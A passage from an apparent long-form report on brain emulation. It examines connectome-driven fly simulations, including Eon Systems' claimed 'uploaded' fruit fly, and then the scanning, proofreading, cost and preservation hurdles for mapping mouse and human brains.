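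Most of these predictions concern whether a neuron or a movement responds, and Shiu and colleagues warn that the predicted firing rates are unlikely to be right. Later work supports the warning. Muñoz Arias reproduced their MN9 rates on FlyWire almost exactly, at about 67 spikes per second for a sugar input of 100, but got about half as much activity from BANC. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) also used BANC, with a different list of synapses, and found that MN9 fired about twice per second even when the sugar input was 200.

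### Fitting the unknown numbers to a task

Shiu's model uses the same values for every cell because nobody has measured the real ones. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) instead kept the measured wiring of 64 types of visual neuron fixed and used a training program to adjust the unknown properties of the cells and synapses until the network could detect motion. Shiu and colleagues count 734 adjustable numbers in a model of this type, compared with one in their own.

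The trained network then predicted activity it had not been trained on, and its predictions agreed with about 25 independent studies, according to *Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant. This is good evidence that wiring and a task together can determine much of what a map leaves out. The method works best where researchers know what a circuit is for, as they do for motion detection. Training also makes it harder to tell how much of the result comes from the wiring alone, because the fitted numbers can compensate for what the map lacks.

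A model with enough adjustable parts may not need a wiring diagram to produce lifelike movement. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes an artificial neural network that learned from recordings of real flies and makes a virtual fly walk and fly convincingly, though its design doesn't come from a connectome. As with the crawling worm models, lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence of a working copy of the brain.

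### Eon's fly

Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, hopes eventually to upload people. On 7 March 2026 its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself and then eats, beside a display of flickering neurons. The next day the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), followed two days later. It is much more cautious than the announcements and describes the work as an integration of published models.

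The system runs in a loop. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, software activates the corresponding sensory neurons in Shiu's model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the software then reads a few output neurons, nearly all of them descending neurons. One, oDN1, sets the forward speed, two others steer, another group triggers grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding. Control programs in NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual fly body, turn these signals into joint movements. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses on the next pass.

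| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | Measurements in the FlyWire map |
| Whether each neuron excites or inhibits | Software predictions from the images |
| Thresholds, delays and time constants | Earlier fly research, with one value for all neurons |
| How strongly virtual sugar or dust activates the senses | Eon's choice |
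| Which output neurons control the body, and how strongly | Eon's choice, guided by published experiments |
| Leg movements in walking | Slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers, trained to imitate real flies |
| Activity in the visual system | The model by Lappalainen and colleagues, with little effect on behaviour |

The brain model therefore only supplies something like "go forward" or "turn left", and the body's controllers coordinate the legs. Eon compares this to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. That is a fair description of the engineering, but in a real fly most of the "engine" is nervous tissue in the cord, which the model lacks. Eon calls the visual activity "decorative".

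Andregg's announcement said the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". That figure is the share of Shiu's 164 predictions that agreed with experiments. It applies to a brain model with no body, tested on feeding and grooming circuits. Nobody has measured how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matches a real fly's. Wissner-Gross's text, which Human Progress reposted, gave 95 per cent for the same brain model. Troitsky Variant points out that the original paper contains no such figure. The 95 per cent may come from the screen of 106 cell types, where the score is 95 per cent.

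Andregg mentioned two limitations in the announcement. Nobody had scanned the fly's body, so Eon could not trace the real motor pathways. The model also has no plasticity, so the simulated fly can't form long-term memories. Hunger, arousal and other internal states are largely missing too. A real fly reacts less to sugar when it has just eaten, but this model would react the same way each time.

Outsiders could check only part of the work. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had published code for its brain model, which derives from Shiu's 2024 paper, but not the new software that links the brain to the body. Troitsky Variant reported that no peer-reviewed paper on the combined system had appeared by mid-October 2026.

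Philip Shiu now works at Eon and holds equity in it, and he also co-wrote the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Andregg lists Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg among Eon's advisers. These overlapping roles are a reason to want independent tests of the virtual fly, though they don't cast doubt on the 2024 experiments.

### The dispute over the word "upload"

Preserving Hope argues that the video can't show whether the connectome does anything useful. The virtual body already has controllers for the fly's movements, so a script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the controllers can hide errors, because they turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into a clean step. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, would instead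 test whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's. An obvious candidate is the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves round as the animal turns. Eon's technical account reports no such comparison.

An experiment published less than three weeks after the video supports these critics. Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body through a small network trained to reproduce a real fly's gait. Troitsky Variant reports that this "digital sphinx" walked with realistic coordination of all six legs, although a worm has no legs and has fewer neurons in total than a fly uses to move its legs. Eon chose its connections between brain and body by hand rather than training them, so the two systems are not equivalent. But the sphinx shows that realistic walking can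 come entirely from what engineers put between a brain model and a body.

Andregg told The Verge, in reply to critics, "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept," and said that there are different levels of upload. Preserving Hope answers that if a partial upload needs only some real wiring, Shiu's model was already one in 2024, and so were many other models that nobody called uploads.

Andregg is right that success comes in degrees, which is why Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder has several rungs. But an upload in the usual sense is a copy of a particular animal, which is rung 5. Eon's fly does not clearly reach even rung 3, which requires basic brain activity such as sleep and waking, because its brain is silent until something stimulates it. Eon comes close to conceding this in its technical account, where it writes that the results don't prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's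 full behaviour. It expects that a wider range of behaviour will require learning and more recordings.

Andregg also said that nobody knows what the virtual fly experiences and that Eon takes the possibility of experience seriously. Mineault says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious, but neither of them offers a test for consciousness.

### Flies that play video games

*Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes many amateur demonstrations prompted by the release of the male map. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, fed each frame of the game Doom into the simulated fly's sensory neurons and used the resulting activity to control the player. Whenever the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine-releasing cells as a punishment signal. Jessica Paquette connected the same map to Super Mario 64, where Mario ran into walls. Another developer's simulated fly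 played Beat Saber, a game about hitting blocks in time to music.

Mineault looked at the demonstrations' source code where he could find it, and concluded that most don't run a full loop from sensation to movement through the connectome. Some developers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, while others trained the connectome's own weights. Either way, he writes, "the connectome is beside the point." The Beat Saber developer said the system was overtrained on a single track, didn't work on others and made little use of its visual input.

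The games don't establish that the map is useful in practice, though Leong concludes that they do. To show that the map helps, a developer would have to scramble the connections, repeat the same training and find that the scrambled fly played worse. Neither Leong nor Mineault mentions anyone who did this, and Eon's account of its own fly includes no such test.

### Shuffling the wires

Two papers from late 2026 do include shuffled controls. Minnick and colleagues ran BANC with Shiu's values unchanged. They first ran the simulation without a body, stimulating 15 pathways whose roles were known from experiments, and wrote down in advance what would count as success. Seven of the pathways carried the signal with the expected effect and stopped working when the team shuffled each neuron's partners.

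Pathways tended to work if they supplied at least 2 per cent of the target neuron's input. One of the failures was a pathway that makes a fly jump to escape. It relies on gap junctions, which the map doesn't show, and it worked once the team added a connection by hand.

The team then connected the network to NeuroMechFly. With the real wiring, the virtual fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in a set of arenas with obstacles. With a shuffled network, in which every neuron kept its number of connections and their signs, it reached only 18 per cent. But much of the navigation came from the interface rather than the wiring. A hand-written rule compared the odour on the fly's left and right and calculated the turn. The network supplied one number to this rule, the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance, and shuffling reduced that number from 1.41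 to 0.11. When the team fixed the number at 1.44 in another arena, the fly with the shuffled network reached an average of 2.55 of three sources, up from 0.10. Muñoz Arias rebuilt a published navigation loop of this design and also traced its success to the hand-written rule.

Minnick and colleagues also added plasticity, which Eon's fly lacks. Their rule weakened certain synapses in the memory centre when the fly received a simulated punishment while smelling an odour. Before training, every fly reached the odour, and afterwards none of 20 did. But flies punished without the odour present also learned to avoid it, because about two-thirds of the memory cells kept firing with or without a smell. In a real fly, only 5 to 10 per cent respond to any one odour. The learning became specific to the odour only after the team cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent of the value implied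 by the map.

Muñoz Arias ran both BANC and the male map in virtual bodies, with the nerve cord's neurons driving the leg joints directly. Some reflexes appeared without engineered help. Sugar made the proboscis extend in every run, and a leg resisted when something pushed its joint. But the connectome never held the fly's body up. With all six legs on the ground, they failed to coordinate and the fly tipped over. To make it walk, Muñoz Arias had to add a controller like the one in Eon's demonstration, so including the nerve cord has not yet removed the need for one. Coordination may depend on properties of neurons that these models leave out, or on senses and muscles that they represent too crudely.

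The same study shuffled the wiring in several ways, usually with five shuffled networks of each kind, so any single comparison is only suggestive. Sugar no longer activated MN9 properly when connections were moved between different types of neuron, or when each neuron's synapse counts were shuffled among its outputs. When neurons swapped partners only within the same cell type, MN9 still fired at a similar or higher rate. The feeding reflex therefore seems to depend on a wiring plan that flies share rather than on one fly's exact connections. A model that gets the reflex right captures behaviour typical of the species. Uploading a particular fly would also require reproducing what that fly had learned and how it differed from others, and none of these studies compared a model with the animal whose brain supplied the map.

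## The mouse: scanning at the scale of a mammal's brain

The house mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fruit fly, in a brain of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. About 52 million are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and 8.6 million are in the neocortex, the outer sheet that handles much of seeing, touch and planning. Mice find their way by memory, form dominance hierarchies and care for their young. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, even genetically identical mice in the same laboratory have lasting differences in how anxious, sociable and curious they are.

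Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. The largest piece with a published map is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. Unlike the fly maps, this map comes with a recording of the same animal's neural activity while it was alive.

### A cubic millimetre of visual cortex

As an example of an impossible request in neuroscience, the biologist Francis Crick in 1979 chose the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the firing of all its neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset that partly meets this request, from a project called MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks).

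The team had to make the recordings first, because the scan would destroy the tissue. At Baylor College of Medicine, they used a mouse whose excitatory neurons made a glowing calcium indicator, as in the worm experiments. They held its head still under a microscope, let it run on a treadmill and showed it videos. Over about a week they made 14 recordings of about 84 minutes each. Most of the footage was ten-second clips from films, sports videos and a virtual environment. They showed six of the clips ten times in every session to check whether a neuron responded to them the same way each time.

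The researchers recorded the responses of about 75,900 neurons this way, with different groups in different sessions. They did not record any inhibitory neurons. The microscope took six to ten images a second, too slow to separate one spike from the next.

They then shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, where staff preserved the brain and cut the piece into 27,972 slices about 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days, with people working in shifts around the clock, ready to stop the machine if it seemed about to lose several slices in a row, because a thin fibre is hard to follow across such a gap. Five automated electron microscopes then photographed the slices for about six months and produced 2 petabytes of images.

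At Princeton, software aligned the images, traced the cells and found 524 million synapses. The team checked the software's detections against synapses that people had marked by hand. About 96 per cent of the detections were real, but the software found only 89 per cent of the synapses present, so the map misses roughly one in nine. The team also had to reconstruct the volume in two parts because they had changed the knife partway through cutting.

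The last step was to match the recorded cells to the traced ones, using blood vessels and cell bodies, which show up in both kinds of image, as landmarks. Experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand, and automatic methods matched about twice as many, agreeing with the experts between 83 and 90 per cent of the time.

### A million corrections

Tracing software makes two kinds of mistake. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge error joins pieces of different neurons. The software assigned 99 per cent of the incoming synapses on dendrites, which are fairly thick, to the right cell. It did far worse on axons, which are much thinner.

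By September 2024 the MICrONS map contained 1,046,656 corrections, most of them made by people, but only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons. That is under 2 per cent of the 84,035 neurons that the software had separated from one another, and not all of those axons were complete. Each axon took between 100 and 1,000 edits. A full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 edits a week, so a single axon could take from a day to two and a half weeks.

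Bae and colleagues follow one corrected neuron, one of the best-mapped cells in the dataset, to show what the map can do. Of its 1,412 outgoing synapses, 1,053 lead to cells identified in the map. The other 359, about a quarter, lead to loose fragments of dendrite. Only 365 lead to neurons that the team had matched to recorded activity.

Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the MICrONS data to study "like-to-like" wiring, the tendency of neurons that respond to similar things to connect with each other. Neuroscientists already had evidence for it in small samples, and the study showed that it holds across the layers of the cortex and between visual areas. Rules like this could help a modeller fill gaps in a map, but they describe a tendency over thousands of pairs of cells and don't give the strength of any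 particular synapse.

### Ways to scan the rest

Electron microscopy remains the standard method because it shows cell membranes in fine detail. But as with the worm, the greyscale images show very little of the chemistry a modeller needs, such as which receptors are at a synapse.

Imaging is also slow. At the pace of MICrONS, five microscopes would take well over 200 years to image a mouse brain. Newer microscopes split the electron beam to image many spots at once. The Allen Institute is using two microscopes with 91 beams each in a project to image up to 10 cubic millimetres in five years, and received about $6.1 million for the first year. A Harvard-led project of the same size, with a budget of $33 million, seems to have lost federal money in 2025, though the work apparently continues. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 of these microscopes could image a whole mouse brain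 in five years, but scaling up directly from the Allen Institute's plan gives about 90.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can separate details that were previously too close together. Technicians embed the preserved tissue in a gel and then swell the gel, which moves the proteins apart while roughly keeping their arrangement. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) describe a version called LICONN in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*. They expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold in each direction, stained all its protein so that the cells stood out, and traced even the thinnest axons. At that expansion, a whole mouse brain would become nearly two litres of gel.

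LICONN took 6.5 hours to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. This is three to four times as fast as a MICrONS electron microscope, not counting the time to swell and stain the tissue. One microscope running without a break would still need about 350 years to image the whole brain, so finishing in five years would take around 70 microscopes. Unlike electron microscopy, LICONN can also show where particular proteins are, but only if they have been labelled. Another group's record is a little over 20 labelled proteins in a single specimen.

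The third method labels the neurons themselves. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, describe it for E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation. They made 18 harmless variants of a protein that fills the whole cell, each with a tag that a different antibody recognises, and put the gene for each variant into a virus. Then they injected the mixture into a living mouse's brain. Each neuron picked up a random handful of viruses and so made a random subset of the 18 proteins, which acts as its barcode. The number of possible barcodes is

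2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143

After the mouse died, the team expanded the tissue fivefold and put it through seven rounds of staining, imaging and washing to read the barcodes. If a fibre disappears into a damaged slice and two candidates come out on the other side, the software can pick the one with the matching barcode. With barcodes, software could trace a fibre eight times as far before making an error as it could with single-colour images.

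PRISM only helps with neurons that the viruses reach, because the others get no barcode. With 70 million neurons and 262,143 barcodes, each barcode would also belong to well over 200 neurons on average, even if all were equally common. Sharing is less of a problem between distant cells, because a barcode only has to differ from those of nearby cells. In the pilot, 80 per cent of cells had a barcode that no other cell in the sample shared. PRISM's developers produced all these results, using one small piece of hippocampus.

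| Method | Finest detail (nanometres) | Largest test described here | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, MICrONS | 4 across, 40 deep | About 0.9 mm³ | 6 months, 5 microscopes |
| Expansion, LICONN | About 20 across, 50 deep | About 0.001 mm³ | 6.5 hours |
| Expansion with barcodes, PRISM | About 35 across, 80 deep | 0.01 mm³ | Seven rounds; total time not given |
| Fast expansion, ExA-SPIM | 250 across, 750 deep at best | Whole mouse brains | 24 hours per colour |

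ExA-SPIM, in the last row, is a light microscope that costs only $175,000 to $250,000 to build. It can scan a whole mouse brain in a day because it captures less detail than full tracing requires. It can follow a few labelled axons across the brain but can't separate all the fibres packed between them.

### Software that proofreads

Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, addresses the errors after the images have been taken. It first identifies fragments of neurons with fairly high confidence, then scores different ways of joining them by how much each resulting shape looks like a real neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest tracing methods have cut important error rates by a factor of ten or more. PATHFINDER can't recover what the images don't show, so a folded or missing slice can still cause errors, and people have to check its output.

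Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, describe how they trained a second model, MoGen, on 1,795 proofread mouse axons. It learned to generate new shapes that experts couldn't tell from real ones, and adding these to PATHFINDER's training data reduced its errors by 4.4 per cent. They estimate that this would save 157 years of one person's work on a whole mouse brain, which gives some idea of how much work remains.

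Other groups are automating the corrections. *Autoproof* (2025) used data from the male fly's nervous system to train a program that finds fragments to join, and obtained 90 per cent of the useful joins with 20 per cent of the usual effort. According to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, proofreading that fly had taken 29 people about 44 person-years of work over three years. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders on data from mice, humans, zebrafish and flies, to train and test such programs. They still call proofreading the step that limits the field.

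### Billions of dollars or a hundred million?

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published an estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain. According to Schons, imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's barcodes and PATHFINDER could make it possible in about five years for $100 million.

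Nearly all of the difference comes from proofreading, which makes up at least 95 per cent of the Wellcome total. The 2023 estimate changed because of a different assumption about how much tissue one person can check in an hour.

Schons writes that PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns an hour. For a brain of 450 cubic millimetres, or 4.5 × 10¹¹ cubic microns, that gives:

4.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 67,200 ≈ 6.7 million hours

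6.7 million hours ÷ 2,000 working hours a year ≈ 3,350 person-years

Schons's wording doesn't make clear whether these are hours of computer time or of human work, and the cost depends heavily on which. In Januszewski and Rieger's figures, 4.4 per cent of the errors correspond to 157 person-years, so all of them correspond to about 3,570 if the work is proportional to the errors. The two results are close enough that the 67,200 is almost certainly the speed of a person correcting PATHFINDER's output.

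At $30 an hour, 6.7 million hours of proofreading would cost about $200 million. This is about 1–3% of $7–21 billion, so PATHFINDER alone accounts for most of the fall in cost. But it is still twice Schons's $100 million budget for the entire project. Even at $15 an hour, proofreading would use the whole budget and leave nothing for imaging. To finish in five years, the project would need about 670 full-time proofreaders.

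Reaching the $100 million figure therefore requires the other two methods as well. If barcodes cut the remaining corrections by the full factor of eight, proofreading would fall to about 420 person-years, or $25 million at $30 an hour. That would leave $75 million for imaging, which might be enough if light microscopes replace electron microscopes. Seventy light microscopes at the price of an ExA-SPIM would cost less than $20 million, but staff, chemicals and storage would be extra. Storage would be a large expense, since Zanichelli and colleagues expect about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of images before compression, at a resolution of 10 nanometres.

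So the claim is arithmetically possible, but the calculation multiplies gains that different teams measured separately. PRISM's eightfold gain is relative to plain tracing of labelled neurons, and PATHFINDER may already avoid many of the errors that barcodes fix. PRISM's images are also coarser than LICONN's, and Payne and colleagues say a next step is to combine barcodes with a stain that shows every cell. They hope that combining such advances will make connectomics 100 times cheaper. The calculation also assumes that a proofreading speed measured on a sample of cortex holds for the rest of the brain, including the cerebellum, which contains most of the neurons.

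Scanning a whole mouse brain may raise problems that don't appear in small samples. Payne and colleagues point out that nobody has yet traced neurons through a block of sliced tissue even a millimetre long on every side, and that a mouse brain would require doing this about 500 times. Januszewski and Rieger, who work on PATHFINDER and have every reason to be optimistic about it, wrote in April 2026 that reconstructing a whole mammal's brain "remains far out of reach". The fall in proofreading cost looks real, though its size could be off by a factor of a few. The five-year schedule is much less well supported, because the Wellcome estimate allowed about five years for imaging alone.

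### Models of the mouse's cortex

Even without the map, modellers have for some years had models of a patch of visual cortex, with 230,000 neurons by the Allen Institute's count and 50,000 by Schons's. In November 2025 Kuriyama and colleagues, a team from Japan and the Allen Institute, ran a model of the entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model had about 9 million neurons, each divided into compartments, and 26 billion synapses. It ran roughly 30 times slower than a living brain.

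Nobody has traced a whole cortex, so the team generated the model's wiring from the Allen Institute's databases, which describe the types of cell and how strongly each region connects to the others. The model has about the right number of connections between the right kinds of cell, but which individual neurons connect is largely random. The wiring therefore doesn't match any actual mouse's, and anything a mouse had learned would be missing. Because of this, and because the model covers only about an eighth of the brain's neurons, it fails two of the criteria for a minimal brain emulation. It does show that computers can handle a model of this size and detail.

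Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simpler model of the whole mouse brain, with one to five electrical units per neuron, would need only about 10¹⁴ calculations a second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One modern graphics chip can calculate that fast, but holding the model in memory would take at least four.

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial neural network trained without the wiring, on recordings of neural activity in mice watching natural videos. A shared part of the network processes the video, and each recorded neuron has a short list of numbers that specify which part of the picture and which visual features it responds to. When the researchers fitted the model to the MICrONS mouse, it could predict how each of more than 70,000 neurons would respond to a video. It could also predict responses to kinds of image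 that were not in its training data, and a neuron's list of numbers gave some information about its anatomy. Ding and colleagues used a network of this kind to measure how similar two neurons' responses were.

By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, this is a very good simulation. Its outputs match the activity of the mouse's neurons, but they come from a network that engineers designed, in which the modeled neurons don't influence one another. Silencing a cell in the mouse would change the activity of the cells it connects to, while deleting that cell from the model would not change the predictions for any other cell.

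An emulation would need both accurate wiring, which the Fugaku model lacks, and activity tested against recordings, as in the predictive network. Scanning can in principle supply the wiring for a whole mouse brain, because dead tissue can be imaged for as long as necessary. Recording activity is harder. The largest recordings of a living mouse cover about a million neurons near the surface of the cortex, a little over 1 per cent of the brain's neurons, at two images a second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent whole-brain recording in mammals for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, then applying those rules to the mouse's wiring map.

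Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, has made the mouse its next target. It built the fly from a finished connectome and a tested brain model, but it has neither for the mouse.

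## Scanning one human brain

An adult human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, roughly 2,700 times the volume of a mouse brain. Researchers have preserved, sliced, imaged and traced a cubic millimetre of human cortex. There are only estimates of what scanning a whole brain would require, and they differ enormously depending on the microscope and on how much checking people would still have to do.

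### Why known methods destroy the brain

A scan needs a resolution of about 15 nanometres to show individual synapses and the thinnest fibres. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is harmless, but its voxels (three-dimensional pixels) are at best about a tenth of a millimetre wide. In human cortex, a voxel of that size contains more than 100,000 synapses.

Smaller voxels give a weaker signal, because the signal comes from the hydrogen nuclei inside them. Shrinking a voxel from 100,000 nanometres wide to 15 would reduce its volume, and therefore its signal, by a factor of

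(100,000 ÷ 15)³ ≈ 3 × 10¹¹

Averaging repeated scans improves the signal-to-noise ratio only with the square root of the scanning time, so recovering the lost signal that way would take about 10²³ times as long. Stronger magnets help, but not nearly that much.

Light can show finer detail, but brain tissue scatters it. Zanichelli and colleagues put the limit for seeing individual cells in a living mouse at a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres, while a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Electron beams need a vacuum and extremely thin slices. X-rays penetrate further, and in 2023 one group used them to resolve individual synapses, but the tissue was frozen and set in a resin chosen to withstand the radiation. X-rays might eventually reduce the slicing needed, but they would still require the brain of a dead donor.

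Scanning a living brain would require getting a sensor close enough to every synapse, in a brain that moves with each heartbeat and keeps changing its synapses. This is harder than getting the data out. The amount of data doesn't by itself support another argument against scanning a living brain, that no physical channel could carry petabytes out of it without doing damage. At 16 bytes for each of about 170 trillion synapses, the finished map would take up 2.7 petabytes, and a single optical fibre can carry the roughly 700 megabits a second needed to send that out over a year. Sandberg and Bostrom leave non-destructive scanning to an appendix, together with the gradual replacement of brain tissue, and nobody has built a device that could do either.

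Unlike the MICrONS map of mouse cortex, the scan would also come with almost no record of the donor's brain activity. Only implanted electrodes can follow single neurons in people, and a widely used implant has just 96 electrodes, all in one small patch of cortex.

### Preserving the brain

Brain tissue begins to break down soon after its blood supply stops. Aldehydes, such as formaldehyde and glutaraldehyde, prevent this by chemically linking proteins, which holds the cells' structure in place. They also kill any cells still alive. Technicians can pump these fixatives through the blood vessels (perfusion) or remove the brain and soak it in them for weeks.

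Fixed brains keep their shape in fluid for decades, but some of their proteins gradually stop binding to antibodies. Cold storage slows this loss but can form ice crystals that tear the tissue, so technicians have to replace much of the water with a kind of antifreeze called a cryoprotectant. Using cryoprotectants without a fixative has had mixed results. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, lists thin slices of rat brain that looked almost as good as untreated ones, but also whole rabbit brains with shrunken cells and images that were hard to interpret.

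Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation applies the fixative first. Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described it in 2015, after testing it on rabbits and pigs. They pumped the fixative, glutaraldehyde, through the brain's blood vessels, gradually added ethylene glycol the same way, and cooled the brain to −135 °C, which turned it into a glass instead of freezing it. Electron microscope images taken after rewarming showed well-preserved synapses.

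This works best if perfusion starts at or very near the time of death. In people who die in ordinary circumstances, delay and diseased blood vessels can prevent the fixative from reaching some regions. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, tried a slower method that doesn't depend on the vessels. They soaked three human brains that had spent at least a month in formaldehyde solution in increasingly strong cryoprotectant, ending with 50 per cent ethylene glycol and 30 per cent sucrose. CT scans showed that the chemicals took longest to reach the deep white matter, which consists of axons wrapped in fatty insulation, and became evenly distributed only after about nine months. The team then stored the brains at −20 °C. When they examined one two months later, it was firm but not frozen.

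To look for finer damage, the team used small samples from two dogs. In the first trial, they soaked the samples for about five days before putting them in the freezer. The grey matter looked similar to unfrozen samples, but the white matter had holes up to ten micrometres across, which the team attributed to ice. In the second trial, they soaked the samples for about eleven days, added glutaraldehyde earlier and removed the cryoprotectant more gradually. These samples had no such holes, and two raters who didn't know which samples had been in the freezer found no significant difference in quality. With six samples in each group, the team could have detected only a large difference. It is also unclear which of the changes prevented the holes.

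All of these electron microscope images came from dogs whose brains received fixative within about 90 minutes of death. The three human brains received it between 46 and 117 hours after death. The study therefore shows that cryoprotectant can reach all parts of a human brain, but it doesn't show that the synapses in those brains were still intact.

*A canine brain bank for comparative neuroscience and brain aging research* (2026) reports recognisable synapses in perfused tissue from two other dogs. But nearly every image had blank areas, probably because cells had swollen before fixation, and the insulation around axons was often damaged. The researchers say they need much more data to determine when such tissue is good enough for automated tracing. Tracing requires better-preserved tissue than recognising synapses does, because software has to follow each fibre through thousands of slices.

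### Would the memories survive?

Fixation changes the tissue even when it works well. Korogod, Petersen and Knott (2015), in *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation*, compared chemically fixed mouse cortex with cortex frozen very rapidly under high pressure. The chemically fixed tissue had less space between cells and fewer docked vesicles, which are packets of transmitter ready for release at a synapse. Modellers might want to count docked vesicles to estimate a synapse's strength. They can correct the count if fixation reduces it by the same proportion everywhere, but they can't recover the original numbers if the reduction varies unpredictably between synapses.

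Some evidence suggests that fixation preserves differences caused by learning. *Enhanced cycling of presynaptic vesicles during long-term potentiation in rat hippocampus* (2025) examines a lasting increase in synaptic strength used as a model of memory, and concludes that aldehyde-fixed slices faithfully retain the structural changes present two hours after the increase began. The fixative probably acted on these slices within seconds, with help from microwaves. A whole brain would take much longer to fix, especially if it were soaked in a bath of fixative.

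In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and two colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists. About 70 per cent agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through its pattern of connections and the strengths of its synapses, but respondents disagreed about which physical features are critical. The median respondent gave about a 40 per cent chance that at least some long-term memories could in theory be extracted from a static snapshot of a brain's structure, and about the same chance that a preserved brain could supply enough information for an emulation. These estimates are opinions, and nobody has tested them by experiment. Andrew McKenzie, who co-wrote the survey, also worked on the cryopreservation study and has a professional interest in brain preservation. Still, the answers show that many neuroscientists take the idea seriously, though very few consider it settled.

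### A cubic millimetre of human cortex

*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) maps tissue from the temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Surgeons had removed the tissue to reach a damaged area underneath. The team quickly put it into fixative, so it was in much better condition than most tissue from dead donors, though epilepsy or its treatment may have altered it slightly.

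The sample was a slab 0.17 millimetres thick, with a volume of 1.05 cubic millimetres. The team cut it into 5,019 slices, imaged them with a 61-beam electron microscope and obtained 1.4 petabytes of aligned images. The sample contained 57,180 cells, including 16,087 neurons and about twice as many glia, the brain's supporting cells. Software detected about 150 million synapses.

People who checked a selection of axons found that the software had missed 11 per cent of excitatory synapses and 35 per cent of inhibitory ones. It also mistook excitatory synapses for inhibitory ones, or the reverse, in about one in seven of those it detected. The team could correct the totals statistically, but that doesn't show where the missing synapses are. An emulation built directly from this map would have too little inhibition, which could lead to runaway activity.

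The map also shows why even a few tracing errors could matter. When an axon connected to another cell, it made just one synapse in 96.5 per cent of cases, but one neuron made 53 synapses onto a single neighbour. If software mistakenly split that neuron's axon, the model could lose an unusually strong connection.

The team proofread only 104 neurons, about 0.6 per cent of those in the sample. In the version of the map used for the analysis, these cells needed an average of 761 corrections each. Even the corrected neurons were fragments, because many axons continue well beyond such a thin slab.

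One figure in circulation for this proofreading is 3.5 hours per neuron. That seems too low for a full correction, since it would mean fixing an error every 17 seconds. At the pace of the mouse proofreaders, 761 corrections would take between one and two weeks. If 3.5 hours were right, proofreading all 86 billion neurons would still take

86 billion × 3.5 hours ≈ 300 billion hours

or about 150 million years of full-time work. This may overstate the work per cell, because about 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which occupies only a tenth of its volume. Most of them are therefore packed into much less space than neurons in the cortex. Scaling the same rate by volume gives about 64 billion hours.

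### From one cubic millimetre to a whole brain

At a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction, a cubic millimetre has 10¹⁵ voxels. A whole brain would have

1.2 million mm³ × 10¹⁵ voxels per mm³ = 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels

At one byte per voxel, the scan would take up 1.2 zettabytes, or 1.2 billion terabytes. Scaling up the 1.4 petabytes from the human sample gives a similar figure of about 1.6 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues allow two bytes per voxel, which would double the first figure.

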